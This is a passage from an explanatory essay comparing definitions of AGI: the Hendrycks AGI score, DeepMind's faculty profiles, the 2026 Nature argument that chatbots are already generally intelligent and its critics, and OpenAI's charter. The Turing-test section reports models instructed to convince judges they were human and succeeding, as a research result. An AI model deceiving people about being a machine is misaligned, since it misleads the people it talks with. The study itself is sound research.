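| Working memory | putting a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
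| Long-term memory storage | recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | saying which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | drawing circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

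Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points: four for induction (finding a rule from examples), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, one for planning, and one for adapting to a hidden rule in a card-sorting task. GPT-5 scored seven, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people, half marks for induction, and none for card sorting.

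A person grades the system using the best evidence available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues name existing benchmarks for some tasks, but they usually treat a high score on one as necessary but not sufficient. They chose this approach because a fixed set of questions becomes a less reliable test once developers train on it. They accept that graders may therefore disagree and publish different scores for the same system.

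The AGI score looks like an IQ, but it is closer to a school report, which counts how much of a syllabus a student has mastered. An IQ compares a person with other people of the same age, so half of the population is always below 100. The AGI score also gives no credit beyond full marks, so GPT-5, which could read far faster than any person, got one point for reading speed, the same as GPT-4.

The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions cover the goals of the Congress of Vienna, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and many people with a degree would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone "highly proficient" in everything they test, rather than a typical graduate. Most humans would therefore score below 100%, though presumably they would lose points in different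 areas from GPT-5.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total AGI score rose by 30 points. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another ten came from mathematics and from reading and writing. Reasoning added seven points, and long-term memory added none.

### Adding up an uneven row

GPT-5 scored 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. The ordinary average is 57%, but the zero for storage makes both the geometric mean and the minimum zero. If GPT-5 had scored 10% on storage, the average would have risen only to 58%, but the geometric mean would have risen to 49%.

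Fourati's coherence measure is a compromise between these extremes. It averages the generalised mean over exponents from 1 down to −1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (Fourati used an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher.) Any system with a zero among its scores gets almost nothing for the half of the range below zero. A system that was perfect at nine abilities but could store no memories would average 90%, but would score less than 40% on Fourati's measure.

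Suppose this nine-tenths-perfect system faces many tasks, each requiring a random selection of the ten abilities, and fails whenever a task requires the one it lacks. If each task requires one ability, the system can do 90% of them, which matches the ordinary average. If each requires three, it can do 70%. If every task requires all ten, it can do none, which matches the minimum. The choice between the average and the minimum therefore depends partly on a factual question: how many abilities do ordinary tasks combine? Writing a letter for someone doesn't require an ear for music, but running an office for a month requires most of the ten abilities.

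In their discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards judging a system by its weakest ability. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst part, warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. But their headline figure is still an average, and that is the figure people repeat.

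Fourati offers two further reasons for the stricter number, and neither is convincing. One is that it agrees with other hard tests. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the model, scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But those grid puzzles require no long-term memory, and the model's zero for long-term memory storage is the main reason for the 24%, so the agreement looks like a coincidence. The agreement also would not have lasted. By late 2026 the leading models solved more than 90% of the same puzzles, but any of them that still scored zero for storage would be below 40% on Fourati's measure.

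The other reason is that averaging also inflates the scores within each ability. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's hearing score with a geometric mean, and it fell from 60% to almost nothing because the model had scored zero on rhyme, rhythm and musical judgement. The same method would give a hearing score near zero to a person who understood every word of a conversation but had no ear for music.

### From GPT-5 to the models of 2026

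By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, GPT-4 (2023) was far from AGI and GPT-5 (2025) was a little over halfway there. In August 2026, their website still showed no scores for later models.

The scores do show where later models could improve. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined each of GPT-5's weak points. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. They sort the advances still needed by size into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs like the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and changes that reshape the whole field, and they put nearly every gap in the first group. On a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024, GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, and people scored 88.9%. On a test of keeping one's bearings in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. The best models barely beat guessing when judging whether a video was physically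 possible.

Some of GPT-5's zeros were specific to that model. It got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts because it invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure knowledge. Anthropic's Claude models of the time invented answers far less often, though still more often than people. The best score available in 2025 might therefore have been slightly above GPT-5's 57%.

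Memory was the exception, as Khoja and Hiscott thought that lasting storage needed a breakthrough, though probably one no larger than the breakthrough that produced reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made these forecasts more secure. Storage is worth ten points, so a model without it could score at most 90%, below the threshold in Khoja's forecasts.

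AI models have very likely improved at reasoning since GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC puzzles as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. The ARC games, in which a player must infer hidden rules from what happens, also resemble the card-sorting task that GPT-5 failed. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 would very likely gain at least some of the three points GPT-5 missed. It's harder to guess how they would do on the tests involving rhythm, mazes or last weekend's film. The AGI Society observed in September 2026 that nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on several abilities in the proposed definitions of AGI.

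### DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers have approached the problem twice. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "emerging", the lowest level for AI on their scale and one step below the level of the median skilled adult. Their definition requires "a wide range" of tasks but does not list them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd credits Hendrycks and colleagues with replacing that vague phrase with ten specific abilities.

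Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, published their own list of ten cognitive faculties in March 2026. They acknowledge the AGI score as an earlier attempt, but think existing efforts leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and checking one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

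The two lists divide the mind differently. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points on the AGI score from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. None of these is a separate faculty on DeepMind's list, which puts world knowledge under memory and understanding a text under perception. Attention and metacognition are separate faculties on DeepMind's list but have no heading in the AGI score. A model with the same skills as GPT-5 would probably look less impressive on DeepMind's list.

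Burnell and colleagues propose to measure each faculty in three steps.

1. The system takes many tasks for each faculty, in several formats, with some that people find easy and some that they find hard. The tasks stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma.
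3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system beat. The ten percentages form its profile.

They also want the testers to report how uncertain each figure is, because a model can give very different answers when given the same task twice. They do not propose combining the ten figures into a total.

Most of the necessary tests did not exist in March 2026, and the three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of imaginary systems. There were good benchmarks for problem solving and general knowledge, though many were public, but there was little for learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. To fill the gaps, the team opened a contest with Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Anyone could design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, and try them out on leading models. The $200,000 in prizes included $10,000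 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on 16 April, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

### One profile, several verdicts

A profile has no total score, so deciding from it whether a system is AGI still requires a rule. The following example compares an imaginary system first with the sample Burnell and colleagues recommend and then with university graduates. Each figure is the percentage of people the system beats.

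| Faculty | Adults with secondary education | University graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55 | 52 |
| Generation | 97 | 90 |
| Attention | 62 | 55 |
| Learning | 58 | 40 |
| Memory | 70 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 85 |
| Metacognition | 54 | 45 |
| Executive functions | 60 | 48 |
| Problem solving | 99 | 96 |
| Social cognition | 65 | 55 |

If AGI means beating the median adult in all ten faculties, this system is AGI. It isn't if the comparison is with the median graduate, because it scores lower in learning, metacognition and executive functions. But it beats the median graduate in the other seven, so it counts as AGI if only a majority of the faculties is required. If the bar is the 90th percentile, it fails against both groups, whether the rule requires all ten faculties or a majority.

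Burnell and colleagues stop short of naming a passing mark. A system below the median in any faculty, they write, has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want more evidence before concluding anything from that. (Beating every human at everything is a stricter demand again.)

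Few people would meet the middle standard, even though it sounds like a description of an ordinary person. By definition, half of the sample is below the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. They are related, as Spearman found, which makes all-round ability more common. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, exactly one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. The other ten people would fail a test that requires a machine only to be "average" at everything, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

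This makes it risky to treat a below-median score as disqualifying. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. That is plausible for GPT-5's memory, which was worse than almost any healthy adult's. It is much less plausible for a system at the 45th percentile in metacognition, since nearly half of people score no higher. A rule requiring every faculty to fall within the normal human range, say above the 5th percentile, would be closer to how people use the word "general" about one another.

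### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A short test is useful to psychologists because it indicates a broader ability. A person who can repeat nine digits backwards probably has a good memory in other respects too. This inference may fail for a machine. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text and none for working memory in sound.

Sometimes a test measures the wrong ability. Khoja and Hiscott describe results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Models did worse than most people when given the problems as pictures, but when given the same problems as written descriptions, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging the grids in ARC puzzles made them much harder for models, though humans would hardly notice the change. In both cases, the models' poor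 results probably came from trouble perceiving the puzzles rather than from poor reasoning. Other human tests are too easy to be informative. *The Catastrophic Paradox* reports that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions, and Burnell and colleagues want several test formats for every faculty, so that an odd result on one format stands out. These precautions should catch cases like the Raven's matrices. But they don't let us infer a machine's other abilities from a few tests, as we can with a person, because that inference rests on a century of data about people. A better way to find out whether a machine can keep a set of accounts is to have it keep some, and Burnell and colleagues themselves say that cognitive tests are no substitute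 for trying a system out on the real job.

### Weights, speed and hearing

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability ten points to encourage breadth, and they concede that other weights would be reasonable. Strangely, planning is worth one point, the same as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 would have scored 90% if only the first four abilities in the table counted, and 27% if only the three kinds of memory did.

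The weights matter less for deciding whether a system is an AGI. GPT-5 fell short of 100% under any weighting that included abilities like memory. The claim that AI was "halfway to AGI" does depend on the weights, and it is misleading even when they are fixed, because the last ten points could take longer than the previous forty.

There is a stronger case against including speed and hearing. Deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, which is hard to reconcile with their section on pitch and rhythm. Burnell and colleagues include hearing, but add that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on the hardware and the network connection. They still want testers to record it throughout, since a self-driving car,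 for example, has to recognise a hazard in time to react.

Without hearing and speed, GPT-5 would have scored 48 out of 80, or 60%, so the dispute over whether they belong makes almost no difference to the result.

### Can notes replace memory?

Storage makes a much larger difference. GPT-5's network did not change after training, so one conversation could not alter it for the next. Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long context, which is the text it can take into account at once, or by letting it search files and the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability covers for a weak one and creates an illusion of generality. They argue that a long context is slow and expensive, and breaks down on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting some of the network's weights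 as new things happen.

Yet their own tests measure only results. In one, the system must provide the grocery list from an earlier conversation, and in another it must format a balance sheet according to a standard agreed that week. An agent of late 2026 that saves notes to a file could do both. A grader would then have to award the points or withhold them because of how the agent did the tasks, and withholding them is hard to reconcile with a definition that consists of tasks. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by grading what a system can do, not how it does it. They say that testers should stay neutral about how a system's memory works, and they judge the model together with its built-in tools, so notes saved to a file would count as memory if they worked well enough.

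Whether a notebook is good enough depends on what needs to be remembered. An agent's notes contain only what it selected to record, whereas a person can usually describe the main conflict in a film they saw last weekend without having prepared for the question. A harness could record everything and search the record later, which would probably cover facts and events. It would help less with skills that improve with practice, such as surgery.

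Burnell and colleagues list forgetting as one of the abilities that make up a good memory, because a complete record includes outdated information. For example, an agent that has saved every version of a grocery list still has to work out which one to use.

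## The 2026 Nature article arguing that chatbots are already generally intelligent

One argument that AGI has already arrived also judges a system by what it can do, however it does it. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made this argument in a February 2026 comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

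Their argument has five premises:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. A system can have it without being perfect, mastering every subject, thinking as humans do or surpassing them.
3. We attribute it to other people because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads.
4. The same kind of evidence should count equally for a machine.
5. The best language models behave in comparable ways.

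It follows that the best language models are generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues assume that humans are generally intelligent, and set aside the view, which LeCun shares, that even people lack general intelligence. They defend the second premise by pointing out that no individual can do every cognitive task, and that humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, reports Chen's complaint that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. This part of the argument is sound, because a standard that excluded chatbots merely for having gaps and making mistakes would exclude everybody. Most critics argue either that the same evidence shouldn't count equally for a machine or that chatbots' behaviour isn't really comparable to people's.

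### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert level covers gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because so few humans reach it.

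For the Turing test, the *Nature* article cites a result that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* article) first reported in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the full set of experiments. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each was the judge in four rounds and the person being judged in four others.

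| System | Persona prompt | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

The persona prompt told the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the model still had instructions to convince the judge that it was human, and background information such as recent news. A score of 50% would mean that judges couldn't tell the machine from the person, but with the persona prompt they chose GPT-4.5 over a real human 73% of the time. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time.

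The result shows that a 2025 chatbot could pass for a person in a short conversation with a stranger, but it is poor evidence of intelligence. A few lines of instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, and they can't have doubled its intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program, and some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Benjamin Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

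Jones and Bergen partly defend the test. They say that because the model competes with a real person each time, it must seem more human than half of those people to pass, and simple tricks alone won't achieve that. But if judges look for slang and typing errors, a model that is good at producing them will win.

By this measure, the chatbots of 2023 were borderline at best. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time in an easier version of the test, where they held one conversation at a time. In earlier three-party tests, judges identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time.

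Chen and colleagues' argument would lose little without the Turing test, because it relies more on expert-level performance, such as writing proofs. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how human its author sounds.

### The objections they answer

Some critics say that language models handle words without understanding the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system has such a model, at least in part, if it can predict that a glass bottle will break on concrete but probably not on a pillow. This is a good reply because it makes a vague complaint testable, though the results are a matter of degree. For example, the best models of 2025 could predict what would happen to the bottle but were poor at spotting physically impossible videos.

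Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers and others, includes two more examples. One contributor reports that the statistician Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but misplaced the labels, such as an "ear" label pointing to a foot. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often leave their real reasons out of their written opinions. Another contributor answered that Leiter's example showed ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a clever person who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake.

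The reply about predictions fails against John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rule book, without understanding any of the answers. As Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues don't address this case. The rule book could cover questions about what would happen if things were different, so answering them can't establish understanding in Searle's sense.

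The Nature article answers the objection that chatbots lack a body by pointing out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. This refutes the idea that intelligence requires moving about. But Hawking grew up with a healthy body, so his example doesn't show that a mind could develop without one. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, puts the objection better. Conner suggests that a body matters because its owner gets feedback from the environment and adapts. The chatbots of 2023 got little such feedback, but the agents of late 2026 get it constantly, from code that fails to run or a game that responds to every key they press, so the objection has lost much of its force.

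Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of bias for including tasks that require a body. Daniel Story noticed that these positions are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting their definition to tasks that don't involve movement, as many others in the field do.

The *Nature* article's reply about agency is weaker. It concedes that models don't form their own goals and typically act only when a user gives them a task. But it says the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi, if we think of the Oracle as a system that answers accurately when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports objects that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence must work out what is worth doing. Choosing what to work on next is a cognitive task that people do every day, so it falls under the article's definition,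 and an oracle might be very intelligent without meeting that definition.

Agents have partly closed this gap since February. In Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems, an agent found the repeating pattern during a side investigation that no human had requested. A human had set the overall goal, but most employees also work toward goals set by someone else.

Another objection is that models don't learn permanently from experience. Chen and colleagues would probably answer by pointing to people with amnesia. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares the models' poor recall to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and rightly thinks that people with such deficits are still generally intelligent. But a person with severe amnesia can't learn a new job, so can't do "almost all" the cognitive tasks that other people can. If general intelligence is defined by tasks, the amnesia reply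 fails for GPT-5, which scored zero for storing memories. Whether it works for the agents of late 2026 depends on how well saved notes make up for the missing memory.

The article answers the objection that chatbots hallucinate, or state made-up facts, by pointing out that humans also have false memories and often assert them confidently. This shows that errors don't rule out intelligence. But another commenter observes that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their own answers might be unreliable, whereas a chatbot's errors are unpredictable. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study in which people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended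 to give a confident verdict anyway. The models in that study were worse than people at recognising the limits of their evidence, which is a serious weakness in an expert but a weakness in only one ability.

The year's results have most weakened the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. In February a contributor to Leiter Reports wrote that there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed the models' solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. That is a fair description of those solutions, some of which an expert could easily have found, but a much less plausible one of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. Mathematicians had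 been unable to prove the hypothesis since 1859. GPT-6 Astra's success at hidden games without instructions also counts against the objection.

### Can behaviour settle the matter?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the whole approach. He wrote on Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table could in principle handle any typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who filled it in.

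Nobody could build such a table. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, and 26 letters and a space alone allow $27^{300}$, or about $10^{429}$, messages of that length. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses size to distinguish knowing a subject from looking up answers. Under its definition, a system knows a subject if it can produce an unlimited number of independent outputs as the subject grows, while the system stays the same size. A multiplication table has to get longer to cover longer numbers, but a person who has learned the method can multiply them without needing a bigger brain.

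Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter. If one unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, a smaller one might too, and he thinks language models are an example. He is right that intelligence can't simply consist of producing the right outputs. But the table contains correct answers only because somebody put them there, and nobody can have given a system the answer to a problem that it was the first to solve.

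Maudlin also argues that treating people and machines differently need not be bias. We know that other people have brains like ours and went to school, and a sensible inference uses everything we know. Bayes' rule shows what difference this makes. Let $U$ mean that the solver understands a subject and $B$ that it solves a certain problem. Then

$$\frac{P(U\mid B)}{P(\text{not }U\mid B)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(B\mid U)}{P(B\mid \text{not }U)} .$$

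The left side is the odds that the solver understands the subject, given that it solved the problem. The first factor on the right is those odds before it tried the problem. The second is how many times more likely the solver is to succeed if it understands the subject than if it doesn't.

Suppose a solver who understands a subject answers a problem in it correctly 90% of the time. A person who doesn't understand the subject and has no books might succeed 1% of the time, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the person understands it by 90. A machine that doesn't understand the subject but was trained on a published solution might succeed 60% of the time, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the machine understands it by only 1.5. If no solution exists anywhere, the machine doesn't have that advantage, and a correct answer is again strong evidence that it understands the subject.

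Chen and colleagues are therefore right that one rule should apply to humans and machines, but wrong if they mean that the same exam result is equally good evidence for both. Maudlin's point weakens much of the evidence available in February, when many tests resembled published material, but it hardly weakens the evidence from new proofs and hidden games.

### One black box or two

In April 2026 *Nature* published *AI and the human mind*, a reply by Alfredo Vannacci. Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes that can be compared by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. Vannacci argues that we don't fully understand how human thought arises, so intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. For language models we already have a sufficient explanation, which is that they predict text by statistical optimisation.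 To establish that a model is intelligent, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci accepts that it is often hard to trace how a model reached a particular output, but says that this complexity doesn't make the system mysterious.

Vannacci's standard would require us to stop calling people intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of nerve cells, because a known mechanism would then fully account for human behaviour. It makes more sense to say that nerve cells are how people manage to be intelligent. Explaining a chatbot's behaviour in terms of text prediction could likewise be compatible with intelligence.

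Chen and colleagues would probably also deny that we have the explanation Vannacci describes. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. "Predicts the next word" describes what developers train a model to do, but not much of what the model learns in order to do it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that the phrase "just next-token predictors" needs more justification than it usually gets. Developers also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, so text prediction no longer fully describes even their training.

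A contributor to Leiter Reports cites research on "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. Induction heads let a model continue a pattern it has never seen before, which is hard to describe as repeating its training data. The same contributor also lists evidence against chatbots having systematic models of the world, so research on how they work internally doesn't yet favour either side.

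Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published another reply in *Nature*, and in a longer version they argue more generally for looking at the processes behind behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. This is a fair warning against inferring too much from one skill. However, an experimenter would also use further behavioural tests to find out what the pigeons could not do. The difference between how people and models rate news sources also showed up in behaviour, once researchers looked at confidence as well as the final rating.

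Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the older and stricter standard. That is a strange choice for critics of behavioural definitions, because Legg and Hutter's formula measures only results.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the evidence is circular. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so treating that appearance as evidence of thought means judging the models by the same standard they were built to meet. The objection works well against the Turing test but less well against programming, as Salvaggio more or less admits, because code either runs or doesn't.

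*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging people and machines by a shared list of processes, including trial and revision, sustained work over time and proper handling of uncertainty. This would make Maudlin's demand that machines do things in "appropriately similar ways" more specific. But the proposal holds that agents with memory working on long tasks so far only "display" sustained work. Without a test that distinguishes displaying a process from having it, the list can't settle the original dispute.

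### Feser: a definition that can't tell gold from pyrite

The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that the article's argument fails whatever the evidence, because its definition of intelligence is flawed. First, the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply tasks that require intelligence. Second, it is too broad because it doesn't separate real intelligence from imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold rather than pyrite. Third, it lists what intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and language, but doesn't explain what intelligence is. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another.

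Chen and colleagues give part of the answer in the *Nature* article, where they say that they are working from clear cases rather than stipulating a definition. People could identify gold from samples long before anyone knew its chemistry, and they distinguished it from pyrite by how it behaved, for example by its weight and softness. Chen and colleagues would probably add that a long original proof is about as good a sample of logical reasoning as anyone could ask for.

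Feser would not accept the proof as evidence. He compares AI to stage magic. However good a trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know how it's done. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so they can only simulate thought. But nerve cells also seem to respond only to physical and chemical signals, so Feser needs a further reason to think that human minds can get from physical signals to meaning and machines can't. He argues for one at length in his book *Immortal Souls*. Readers who reject that part of his philosophy have little reason to accept the comparison with magic. No benchmark or discovery could change his verdict, so the systems of late 2026 don't settle the disagreement.

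### Human-level at what?

A milder criticism concerns the phrase "human-level" in the title. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post about the article, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities". If so, AI could have reached human level in some abilities and not in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly reject a single scale and expect AI to be "strange", with a jagged profile of abilities unlike any person's. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social and collective, so comparing a machine with an isolated person leaves out much of it.

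Chen and colleagues can accept most of this. They themselves call machine intelligence "alien", and their argument requires only enough breadth and depth, not the same profile of abilities as a person. But the criticism exposes a weakness in arguing from clear cases, a method that works well when a new case resembles an old one in most respects. A chatbot can write essays and solve equations like a person, but it forgets each conversation, which no person does. We can't determine from the clear cases whether the similarity or the difference matters more. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that chatbots are "human-level" more than the claim that they are "generally intelligent".

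### The essay of 2023

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached the same conclusion more than two years earlier, about much weaker chatbots. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compare those systems to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of work. The two writers expect people to look back on the chatbots of 2023 in the same way.

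The essay lists five kinds of generality: the topics a model covers, the tasks it performs, the kinds of input it handles (such as text and images), the languages it uses, and its ability to follow new instructions. The last is the most important to the essay's argument. Earlier programs could do only the tasks engineers had prepared them for, even if there were many, while a language model can attempt anything a user can describe. The essay gives the example of asking for "equiantonyms", a word invented for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that answers "give" and "take" has learned a new task from one sentence.

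Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate.

The essay makes a good case that the chatbots of 2023 could attempt a broad range of tasks. Attempting a task is a low standard, though, and Chen and colleagues also ask for strong performance. By the essay's standard, AGI had arrived by 2023, but the *Nature* article's standard was met closer to 2025 or early 2026, when models began to reach expert level in several fields.

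Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish empirical objections from prescriptive ones. An empirical objection is a prediction that a certain method won't work, and a system using that method refutes it by passing a well-made test. A prescriptive objection is a requirement that the system work in a certain way, whatever it achieves. They reject prescriptive objections and say that critics who find a test inadequate should improve it. The stochastic-parrot objection was largely empirical and has fared badly. Feser's objection is prescriptive, and in practice so is Vannacci's.

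### Bach and the amount of reading

Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet is also prescriptive, but it is harder to dismiss, because many people consider learning quickly part of intelligence. According to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, the models of 2023 were trained on hundreds of gigabytes of text. A novel is about half a megabyte, so 300 gigabytes is about 600,000 novels. A person who read one a day would need more than 1,600 years to finish.

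Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled, but most people would say that the faster learner had more talent for chess, and for Chollet that difference is what should be measured. The reply therefore works only for those who already think of intelligence as the ability a system ends up with.

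Bach, however, wants a system that reads less than people do and reasons better. No human meets that standard, so it can't be a requirement for the kind of general intelligence that humans have. A fairer standard would require a machine to learn from about as much experience as a person needs. GPT-6 Astra did this within individual ARC games, but it had already learned from all the text it was trained on.

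## OpenAI's definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. This definition ignores how a system works, including how much it had to read, which was Bach's complaint. The charter dates from April 2018 and has kept the same wording since at least March 2019, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

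OpenAI's charter doesn't explain why the company chose this definition, but it suits the promises made there. OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power. Both promises would matter a great deal if machines could do most of the work that people now do for pay. OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. This would typically happen once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, so someone would have to decide what counts as having built AGI.

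### What the words require

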